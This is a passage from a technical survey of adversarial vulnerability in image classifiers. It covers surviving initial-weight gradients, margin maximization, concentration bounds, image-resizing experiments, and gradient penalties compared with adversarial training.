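The two statements cannot both hold for the same network when m is at least d and the starting function is not negligible. The correction can then reproduce any quadratic function, including the target minus the starting function. Training to the lowest test error therefore cancels the starting function, and the network ends up with exactly the target's gradient. The extra gradient appears if one fits the correction to the target as though the starting function were zero, but then the starting function also adds to the test error.

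The example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, with unlimited data that vary in every direction, a network that reaches zero test error has no gradient left over from its starting weights. Real training sets are finite and vary very little in many directions.

### Directions the data never use

Suppose every training input has two coordinates and the second is always zero. The weights on the second coordinate never affect the output on the training data, so training leaves them at their random initial values. At test time, an attacker can make the second coordinate nonzero, and those weights then affect the output.

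Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, develop this idea for data in any linear subspace. Their network has one hidden layer without biases. The first-layer weights start with variance 1/d, as in LeCun initialization, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. Each gradient update to a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the data's subspace. Training therefore never changes the component of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace.

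#### A lower bound on the surviving gradient

Let d be the input dimension and ℓ the number of dimensions that the data do not use, so that the data's subspace has dimension d − ℓ. Let m be the number of hidden neurons and k the number whose gates are open at an input x₀ in the subspace. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of the output's gradient at x₀ that lies in the unused directions has ℓ2 norm at least

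√(kℓ / (2md)).

The proof uses the fact that, for inputs in the subspace, the perpendicular weights affect neither the training nor the gates. They therefore remain independent Gaussian values after training, and the unused part of the gradient is a sum of k of these random vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Its length is close to √(kℓ/(md)), and the factor of 2 in the bound allows for chance variation.

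CIFAR-10 gives a realistic size for ℓ. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of its images, whose input dimension is 3,072. If we treat the other 2,856 directions as unused and assume that half of the gates are open, the bound is

√(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)) ≈ 0.48.

The whole gradient at initialization has length about 0.71, and its component in directions that training cannot change typically has length 0.68. Almost all of the starting gradient therefore lies in those directions.

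The ℓ1 norm also stays large after training. The unused part of the gradient is random and independent of the trained part, so the trained part cannot systematically cancel it. The average ℓ1 norm of the whole gradient is therefore at least 0.80·ℓ·√(k/(md)). For the CIFAR-10 figures, this bound is 29, compared with 31 at initialization. The bound still grows like √d if the share of unused directions stays constant or rises with image resolution and the share of open gates stays constant.

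#### From the gradient to a changed label

The paper also proves that a perturbation in the unused directions flips the sign of the output. The perturbation is the sum of all neurons' unused weight components, each with a sign that depends on that neuron's output weight. It lies along the same line for every input in the subspace, so the attacker only has to choose its sign and length for each input.

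The perturbation raises the weighted sums of neurons whose output weights oppose the current label, and it does not raise those of neurons that support it. Melamed and colleagues do not use the gradient itself, because they could not guarantee that closed gates would stay closed along it. If k′ is the number of open neurons that oppose the label, the length of the perturbation is at most

8√2·|f(x₀)|·(m/k′)·√(d/ℓ).

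The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons with the CIFAR-10 figures. If a quarter of the neurons are open and oppose the label, the guaranteed perturbation for an output of 1 has length 47, while a normalized image has length √3,072 ≈ 55. The gradient bound suggests a much shorter perturbation, of about 1/0.48 ≈ 2, but that estimate relies on the network being nearly linear. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof method.

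The length of the adversarial perturbation also depends on the size of the output. With the logistic loss, training slows sharply once every training point has a confident output, and they estimate that it effectively stops by the time the smallest output reaches about log²d. For very large d, this is much less than √d, the length of the input, so the points with the smallest outputs have relatively short adversarial perturbations. At d = 3,072, however, log²d is about 64, which is more than the length of the image, so the estimate is useful only for much larger inputs.

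#### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularization

The large gradient here again comes from the starting weights, so making them smaller reduces it. If their standard deviation is β, the unused part of the gradient has length at most β·√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. For β = 1/(d√2), this bound is at most 1/√d. To first order, changing an output of 1 through these directions then takes a perturbation about as long as a normalized image.

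Smaller weights would not make a random bias-free network more robust, because they shrink the output along with the gradient. Here training restores the output on the data but leaves the unused weights small.

L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, has the same effect more gradually. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ, and fitting the data does not counteract this shrinkage. The gradient reaches the small size above when (1 − ηλ)^T falls to 1/√(2d), where T is the number of steps. For d = 3,072, η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, this takes about 44,000 steps.

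Melamed and colleagues illustrated both remedies on seven points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a flat grid in three-dimensional space. They trained all layers, a case the theorem does not cover. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line or grid. Dividing the starting weights by 3, or adding L2 regularization, moved the boundary much farther away. A five-layer network trained on the seven points behaved similarly.

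Another experiment measured attack distances in three-layer networks with 784 inputs, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, successful attacks needed longer perturbations, both in the unused directions and when the direction was unrestricted. Attacks within the data's subspace needed about the same length as before. The projection makes MNIST satisfy the theorem's assumption exactly, so this experiment does not show how much the remedy helps on the original images.

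### Large gradients that training itself selects

In another setting, the vulnerability comes from the solutions that training reaches, not from leftover starting weights. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training point correctly. In the long run, gradient flow tends towards large-margin networks, which give every training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign while keeping the sum of squared weights small.

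Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that this preference can lead to fragile networks. According to Melamed and colleagues' summary, the result applies to two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal inputs. In every network to which gradient flow might converge, each training point has a small perturbation that flips the sign of the output.

An idealized example shows how this can happen even though a robust network exists. The n training inputs have length √d and are exactly orthogonal, with half labeled +1 and half −1.

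A robust network can give each training input x_i its own neuron, ReLU(2·x_i·x/d − 1), with the label as its output weight. At x_i, this neuron's weighted sum is 1 and every other neuron's is −1, so only this neuron's gate is open. A perturbation shorter than √d/2, which is half the input's length, changes each sum by less than 1, so no gate switches and the label stays the same.

The same data also fit a network with only two neurons and no biases. Let p be the sum of the positive inputs and q the sum of the negative ones, and take

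f(x) = ReLU(p·x)/d − ReLU(q·x)/d.

The two-neuron network gives +1 at every positive input and −1 at every negative one, with far smaller weights than the robust network. For 100 inputs with d = 3,072, the smallest possible sum of squared weights and biases is about 200 for the robust network and 0.5 for the two-neuron network. Most of the difference comes from the robust network's biases. Among networks without biases, none fits these data with smaller weights than the two-neuron network.

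But the two-neuron network is fragile. If an attacker moves a positive input in the direction q − p, the positive neuron's value falls and the negative neuron's value rises from zero. The input moves slightly towards every negative training point and away from every positive one, and the effects add up. The output reaches zero after a distance of

√(d/n).

For 100 inputs and d = 3,072, this distance is 5.5, or 10% of the input's length, compared with at least 50% for the robust network. A preference for small weights therefore favours the fragile solution.

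The distance is 1/√n of the input's length, where n is the number of training points, so this fraction does not depend on d. If the coordinates of the training inputs look like random signs, the sign attack succeeds when each coordinate moves by about 1/(0.80·√n), also regardless of image size. This mechanism makes networks fragile without making larger images easier to attack. It would produce √d growth only if n grew in proportion to d.

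Vardi and colleagues' theorem has strict conditions. Melamed and colleagues point out that it limits the number of training points and their correlations, assumes that training continues forever, and covers adversarial examples only at the training points. Their own theorem does not need these conditions, but it requires the data to lie in a subspace.

### How well the assumptions fit practical networks

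All three proofs that trained networks are vulnerable apply to two-layer, fully connected ReLU networks, and the first two train only the first layer. Practical image classifiers are deep and mostly convolutional, so the proofs do not establish whether the same mechanisms could operate in them.

Lazy training, in which the weights and therefore the gradient stay close to their starting values, is the least realistic assumption. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks with average pooling, gradients grew about tenfold during training. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives similar evidence from fully connected ReLU networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer. After training on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional variant of MNIST, lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose with each layer beyond the second, but they showed no such trend at initialization.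 The paper concludes that studying initialization alone is not enough. Because these networks are narrow, the results do not contradict the theory of very wide ones, but the networks are closer to those people use.

Unused directions are more plausible in fully connected networks. Photographs do not lie exactly in a subspace, but they vary little in most directions. In CIFAR-10, the 216 strongest directions account for 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 share the rest, so an image varies on average about 16 times less along a weak direction than along a strong one. Weight updates in the weak directions are small but not zero, so they can add up over long training. How much of the starting gradient survives then depends on the length of training and on regularization, and the theorem does not determine it because it assumes an exact subspace.

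The argument is much weaker for convolutional networks. A first-layer filter that covers 3×3 pixels of a colour image has only 27 weights, and the network applies it to patches from every position in every training image. These patches vary in all 27 directions, though not equally, so training can change every weight in the filter. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks for future work.

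Margin maximization is a reasonable description of long training with the logistic loss. According to Melamed and colleagues, over 90% of the training points lay exactly on the margin in experiments with random points from a sphere, and other work found a large share of CIFAR-10 images there. The assumption that inputs are nearly orthogonal fits photographs much less well. If 98 directions hold 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, as Melamed and colleagues report, the typical cosine between two centred images of equal length is at least about 0.09, five times its value for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. With 50,000 training images, these overlaps add up to far more than an image's own contribution to a shared neuron, so the calculation for orthogonal inputs does not apply.

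The effect of smaller starting weights should also depend on the mechanism. If the gradient survives in unused directions, smaller starting weights should reduce the gradient without affecting the fit to the data. In a lazily trained network, the weights would have to move further relative to their starting size, which can take the network out of the lazy regime. If margin maximization is the cause, smaller starting weights should make little lasting difference, because the limiting network has small weights relative to its margin in any case.

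## Experiments that vary the input size of trained networks

The proofs about trained networks do not cover convolutional image classifiers, so the evidence for those classifiers is experimental. Large photographs contain more detail than small ones, so networks trained on each differ in their task as well as their input dimension. In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoided this problem by enlarging images without adding information.

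### CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels

The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs, enlarged from 32×32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a square block. At the largest size, each original pixel becomes 64 identical ones, and the input dimension d rises from 3,072 to 196,608. The √d law predicts that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows eightfold.

For each input size, the researchers trained separate convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. Each network had eight convolutional layers of 64 channels with batch normalization and ReLUs, max-pooling after every second layer, and a final max-pooling layer that kept one value per channel. They used dilated filters, which read pixels 1, 2, 4 or 8 positions apart, to cover similar parts of the picture at every size. They also varied the strength of PGD training, starting from none. They then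 measured loss gradients on test images and attacked the networks with perturbations of 0.08% of the pixel range.

After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and larger images were easier to attack. Accuracy was the same at all four sizes, as expected when the extra pixels are copies. At each size, the average gradient norm almost determined the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed.

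PGD training made the growth with √d less steep, and strong enough training removed it. The growth had nearly vanished when the training perturbations reached about 0.01% of the pixel range, an eighth of the size of the test attack, and accuracy began to fall at about the same point. PGD-trained networks of equal accuracy were about equally vulnerable at every image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that PGD training acts as if it first shrank the images back to 32×32. The results fit that description but do not establish that the trained filters average the copies.

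The copied pixels may also have distorted the measured gradients. A dilated filter reads pixels one block apart, so it gives the same output at every copy of a pixel. If the pooling windows line up with the blocks, the first max-pooling layer in the networks for enlarged images compares four equal numbers. Deep-learning software usually assigns the derivative to only one of the tied entries and zero to the others. The ties continue until pooling has merged all the copies, so the computed gradient at an unperturbed image would have at most 3,072 nonzero coordinates at every image size. Its ℓ1 norm could then grow like √d only if its ℓ2 norm also grew, whereas in the theory the ℓ2 norm stays constant and the ℓ1 norm grows because the gradient spreads over more pixels.

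Two of the paper's observations fit this explanation, although both could have other causes. The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm did not simply grow like √d, and at 256×256, the attack raised the loss about twice as much as the gradient at the original image predicted.

### Gradients on training images and test images

For about the first 50 epochs, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient behaved similarly on training and test images. After that, it fell steadily on training images and stopped depending on image size, even without PGD training, while on test images it rose and scaled like √d.

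The networks also became more vulnerable late in training. At 256×256 pixels, with little or no PGD training, the cross-entropy loss on test images reached its minimum after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose sharply, while the error rate kept falling. The share of test images whose label the attack could change rose along with the loss. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest would therefore have made these networks less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

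Training and test gradients differed in a related way in an earlier experiment. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) tracked the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient in networks trained on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. The norm on test images closely followed the generalization gap (the difference between performance on training and test data), but the norm on training images predicted the gap poorly for two of the architectures, VGGNet and NIN.

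#### Reversion to initialization or growing logits

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to recover their initial gradient properties away from the training images. But they measured the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence.

Take two classes, and let m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient has norm

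‖∇L‖₁ = ‖∇m‖₁ / (1 + e^m),

where 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability the network gives the wrong class. Suppose ‖∇m‖₁ = 100 both at a training image with m = 8 and at a misclassified test image with m = −4. The next table gives the loss gradients before and after further training that does nothing but double the logits.

| Image | ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient before | After doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
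| Training image, m = 8 | 0.03 | 0.00002 |
| Misclassified test image, m = −4 | 98 | 200 |

The loss gradient shrinks on the training image and grows on the test image, where the loss doubles from 4 to 8. But the network still gives every image the same label and has the same adversarial examples. Long cross-entropy training tends to increase the logits in this way because the weights keep growing.

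This suggests another reading of the experiment, in which the logit gradients also grow like √d on training images but the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes hide the growth. If so, training did not remove the √d growth anywhere.

Growing logits cannot be the whole explanation. Scaling the logits does not affect vulnerability to label changes, yet this vulnerability also rose with image size and late in training. To first order, the logit gradients near test images must therefore have grown relative to the gaps between the logits.

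That still does not show that the networks return to their initial state. With either random or learned weights, the gradient's ℓ1 norm scales like √d whenever its ℓ2 norm is independent of image size and the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. Some of the initial gradient could well remain after training, because copying pixels confines the images to a subspace, as in Melamed and colleagues' proof for fully connected networks.

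To separate the two readings, one could measure the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits and divide it by the typical size of that network's logits. This ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the logits and does not involve the probabilities. If training removes the √d growth only near training images, the ratio should grow like √d on test images but not on training images. If the network's confidence hides the growth, the ratio should grow like √d on both.

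Testing for a return to initialization would also require comparing the direction of the logit gradient at a test image before and after training. If the cosine between the two gradients is well above 1/√d, the typical size for unrelated directions, part of the initial gradient remains.

### The argument that the data are to blame

Another explanation for the vulnerability of large images applies isoperimetry, which Daniely used for random convolutional networks, to the data. If the inputs of a class spread out widely enough, almost all of them lie close to a region that the classifier labels differently. This explanation does not involve gradients or weights.

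#### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where this argument is exact. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on.

The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but a gradient-based search that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

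Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from a random point on a sphere to a classifier's nearest error, given its error rate. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. A Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap containing 1% of the sphere begins at height 2.33/√d. Most points have heights near zero, so they are only about 2.33/√d from the cap, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances were close to this limit wherever they could estimate the error rate.

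The limit shrinks as 1/√d relative to the length of the input, just as in random networks. So if vulnerability grows like √d in an experiment, we can't tell from that growth alone whether the data or the starting weights cause it.

However, the theorem limits robustness only for classifiers that make errors. With enough data, a network whose hidden neurons square their weighted sums learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

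Gilmer and colleagues also found that the limit does not explain vulnerability on MNIST. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. But by cutting the data along one of the directions in which the digits vary most, they could construct a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. Errors could therefore lie about five times farther away than they did for this network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that bounds for spheres alone probably don't explain practical adversarial examples.

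#### Images in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a d-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class. A random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

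1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This is the formula that follows from their proof. The theorem as printed has exp(−2πε²), which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typo.

If the class is uniform over the whole cube, U is 1, and by the bound at least 99.3% of images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. This holds at any input dimension, although the cube for 224×224 colour images has a diagonal of length 388.

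But the guarantee weakens quickly if the class is less spread out. Suppose each pixel takes values only in an interval of length 0.9. Then U = (1/0.9)^d, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10 for 32×32 images and 71 for 224×224 images. At both sizes, each coordinate typically changes by 18% of the pixel range. The required change per pixel no longer shrinks as the images grow, so the theorem does not predict that larger images are easier to attack.

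Real image classes are far more concentrated than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with their main directions of variation and calculated its volume as e^(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. With λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees nothing until the typical change per coordinate reaches about half the pixel range, while the attacks in their experiments typically needed 1% or less. The volumes are rough, because most of the 30,000 or more images per class were made by rotating, cropping or filtering a few hundred originals, but the bound still falls far short of explaining the attacks.

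The proof that adversarial examples are inevitable doesn't apply to data concentrated in this way, but a robust classifier exists only if the classes also lie far enough apart. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere in which a simple classifier becomes quite robust once both classes are concentrated in separate regions.

The cube theorem's general bound is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks, for which the √d law makes its clearest prediction. The bound is the same as for ℓ2 attacks, so it is useful only when ε is close to the full pixel range. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the cube rather than a weakness in their proof. They obtain a stronger bound for classes to which the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube.

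#### Enlarged MNIST digits

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged images by copying pixels, using MNIST digits at 28×28, 56×56 and 112×112. After ordinary training, classifiers for larger digits were much easier to fool with perturbations of the same ℓ2 length. Robustness fell more than the theory of random networks predicts, since in that theory the ℓ2 distance to a label change does not depend on image size.

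Adversarial training removed the decline. Each time the side length of the image doubled, the ℓ2 length of the perturbations needed to fool the classifier also doubled, so the change per pixel stayed the same. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiment, where strong PGD training removed the dependence on image size.

Shafahi and colleagues compared classifiers for 56×56 digits with classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs to separate the effect of dimension from that of image content. Both tasks have ten classes and nearly the same input dimension (3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs). The photograph classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that complex image classes are harder to defend, and that high dimension by itself is not the cause. They attribute the greater vulnerability of ordinarily trained classifiers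 on enlarged digits to the training process.

### Averaging the copied pixels

A construction proves that enlarging images in this way does not necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. Any classifier for 32×32 images can classify enlarged images if each block of copies is first replaced with its average. On unperturbed images, these averages equal the original pixels, so accuracy is unchanged.

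Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of the enlarged image by at most ε. The average of each block also changes by at most ε, so an attacker could have made the same change to the small image directly. Conversely, an attacker can reproduce any perturbation of the small image by applying each pixel's change to its whole block. The two classifiers are therefore equally vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks of size ε.

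Calculating the gradient leads to the same conclusion. If each block has b×b copies of a pixel, each copy receives 1/b² of the original pixel's derivative, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm stays the same. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a random 32×32 network with an ℓ1 norm of 44 keeps that norm when it is adapted to 256×256 images by averaging, whereas a standard random network for 256×256 images has a norm of 354.

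Shafahi and colleagues use the same construction for ℓ2 attacks. Averaging divides the ℓ2 length of a perturbation by at least b, so an attack on the enlarged image must be b times as long, which is the same change per pixel.

For any classifier of the original images, there is a classifier of the enlarged images that is just as accurate and no more vulnerable. The √d growth in the CIFAR-10 experiment therefore comes from the networks that ordinary training produces, not from image size alone. The experiment does not show whether the starting weights, the architecture or the training objective is responsible.

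### Photographs with real detail

Averaging also works on photographs taken at high resolution, but then it discards detail and may lower accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether the extra detail is worth the extra vulnerability.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256×256 pixels, a collection they called Mini-ImageNet. They merged similar classes into 12, and this time they made the smaller versions by shrinking the photographs.

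Vulnerability depended on input dimension in much the same way as before. These images contain no blocks of copied pixels, so ties in the max-pooling layers can't explain that result.

On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, PGD training produced the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, but on Mini-ImageNet the trade-off was much better for full-size images than for reduced ones. PGD training can therefore use the extra detail in full-size images without adding all the extra vulnerability, and it works better than shrinking the images before classifying them.

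*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports a similar advantage when only the test images change size. Adversarially trained networks were most accurate under ℓ∞ attack at test resolutions of 256 or 288, which are higher than their training resolution. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it also improves accuracy on unperturbed images, and the second effect was larger. The advantage shrank for stronger attacks and was marginal for ℓ2 attacks with a fixed change per pixel.

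### Later experiments on other architectures

Several later studies also found that larger images are easier to attack, but they measured attacks rather than the growth of the gradient norm with √d. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks rose with resolution, although the estimated number of dimensions in which the images vary did not. The study also added grey borders to small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The trained networks became more vulnerable as the border grew, even though it carries no information and a classifier could ignore it.

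Vulnerability does not always grow with input size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the input size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under most attacks it was also poor for very small images. The paper contrasts this with the steady growth in vulnerability reported by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that very small images lose details that distinguish the classes, whereas enlarging images by copying pixels preserves them.

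The largest of these experiments, a 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, used 192 networks and photographs reduced to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. Three of the four base architectures were convolutional, and the fourth used CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, with or without defences. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger perturbations than causing any error, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions.

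Adversarial training did not remove the dependence on input size in this study. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the mean squared error needed for a 90% attack success rate on the seed photographs still fell about 30-fold between 64×64 and 400×400 pixels. The training method may explain why this result differs from the earlier experiments. Each training attack stopped as soon as it changed the label, so the networks did not train against the same change per pixel at every resolution.

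The convolutional networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet rather than random weights. Their results are evidence about image size in practical classifiers, but they do not directly test whether the √d growth at initialization persists after training.

#### The transformer test

The CLIP experiment varied the size of the original image but not the input dimension of the encoder. The study kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the small classifier on top of it. It resized every image to 224×224 pixels before passing it to the encoder, but the attacker could alter the original image, which had from 12,288 to 480,000 coordinates.

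For the undefended CLIP classifiers on seed photographs, the required mean squared error fell tenfold as the input size increased from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. It would have fallen 39-fold if the ℓ2 distance had stayed constant, as it does in the theory of random networks.

Part of this fall comes from the attacker's greater freedom. When a network enlarges a small image before processing it, an attacker who can change only the small image can make only smooth changes to the enlarged one. An attacker with direct access to the enlarged image can make those changes and many others. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compared these two attackers on the same detectors, which flag images from classes outside the training data, and found that attacks through the small images were less successful.

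No published study appears to have measured whether the ℓ1 norm of a transformer's input gradient grows with √d, either at initialization or after training. To test this, experimenters would have to train separate transformers from random weights at several input sizes. They would also have to choose between larger patches, which increase the in-degree of the first layer, and more patches, which leave that in-degree unchanged but give the attention layers more inputs to combine.

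## Experiments that penalize the gradient or change the starting weights

The resizing experiments show that large gradients and high vulnerability occur together in trained networks, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to penalize large gradients during training and check whether vulnerability falls. Retraining from different starting weights tests whether initialization still matters after training.

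### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

A gradient penalty adds a multiple of the loss gradient's norm to the training loss L. Under the most harmful ℓp attack of size ε, the loss rises to first order from L to L + ε·‖∇L‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. Adversarial augmentation trains on the average of the losses before and after the attack, which is

½·[L + (L + ε·‖∇L‖_q)] = L + (ε/2)·‖∇L‖_q.

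Averaging the losses on an original image and its attacked version is approximately the same as adding a gradient penalty of strength ε/2 to the ordinary loss, where ε is the attack size. For example, if an image has a loss of 0.3 and a gradient with ℓ1 norm 20, a sign attack of size 0.025 raises the loss to about 0.8, and both methods give a training loss of about 0.55. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples therefore corresponds to penalizing the ℓ1 norm, and training on ℓ2 attacks to penalizing the ℓ2 norm. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 penalty in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

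The two methods agree only while the loss stays close to linear over the whole attack, so comparing them also tests the linear approximation.

### The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this comparison with small convolutional networks, each with six strided layers of 64 channels, batch normalization and ReLUs. They trained the networks with ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, with one-step adversarial augmentation using ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, or with PGD training using seven steps per attack. They varied the strength of each method. They then attacked the networks with PGD perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one intensity level in an 8-bit image.

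Each penalty produced nearly the same gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy as the one-step augmentation of matching strength. PGD training gave similar curves, although its attacks do not rely on a single linear estimate. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions also gave nearly the same results once the team converted their strengths to hold the change per pixel fixed.

Networks whose loss gradients had the same average ℓ1 norm were about equally easy to attack, whichever training method was used. Vulnerability to other attacks was also closely related to this norm. Across ten networks trained with different strengths of the ℓ1 penalty, single-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, succeeded at different rates, but each rate rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

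Growing confidence shrinks the loss gradient without changing any predicted label. It cannot explain these results by itself, because the penalties reduced the share of images whose predicted label an attack could change.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which averages the squared ℓ2 distance between the logit gradients of every pair of classes, regardless of the predicted probabilities. At high strengths, it reduced accuracy more than the loss-gradient penalty did for the same robustness. The loss-gradient penalty acts mainly on classes with a non-negligible probability, which they connect to the idea that only images near a decision boundary need smaller gradients.

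Penalizing either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the gradient reduced both, because their averages were almost exactly proportional across the networks. The paper points out that this pattern would arise if the gradient's coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, as in a random network. But it would also arise if the gradient's length changed while its spread over the pixels stayed the same, so the proportionality does not show that training preserved the starting gradient.

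On the CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256×256 pixels, the first-order estimate captured only about half of the damage, so gradients were larger around the images than at them. The gradient norm at the image was still a stable indicator of the damage throughout training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the larger gradients nearby might explain why training on iterative attacks works better in practice than training on single-step ones.

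### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Earlier gradient penalties had not matched adversarial training on large photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) came close in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* by applying an ℓ1 gradient penalty to Swin-B, a vision transformer that compares image patches within local windows. They used ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

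| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| PGD training, three steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The penalized network trained only on unperturbed images, and each batch took 63% as long as with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, with a different network and attacks of size 8/255, training with the penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% without an attack. PGD training gave 42.1% and 69.8%, respectively.

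The team's checks suggest that the penalty did not defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradient uninformative while adversarial examples remained nearby. Perturbations computed on the PGD-trained network left the penalized network with 63.6% accuracy, while those computed on the penalized network itself reduced it to 54%. Its own gradients were therefore more useful to an attacker than those of another robust network. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points.

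Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured publicly available networks. The loss gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 in an ordinary Swin-B and 37 in an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images where a PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. The gap between 11 and 76 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported accuracies imply that more than half of the "successes" were images the network had already misclassified. Loss gradients tend to be large on such images even without an attack.

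#### Why the activation function matters

The same penalty failed on a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made versions of a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, using GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions shaped roughly like the ReLU. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version with the penalty and with PGD training. The next table again gives percentages of correct classifications, with attacks of 4/255.

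| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, attacked | PGD training, no attack | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a change in the weights turns a neuron on or off. A training step calculates how the penalty depends on the weights while treating each neuron's on/off state as fixed, so it does not account for these jumps. With a smooth activation, each neuron's slope changes gradually, and the calculation includes that change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower the penalty in a ReLU network.

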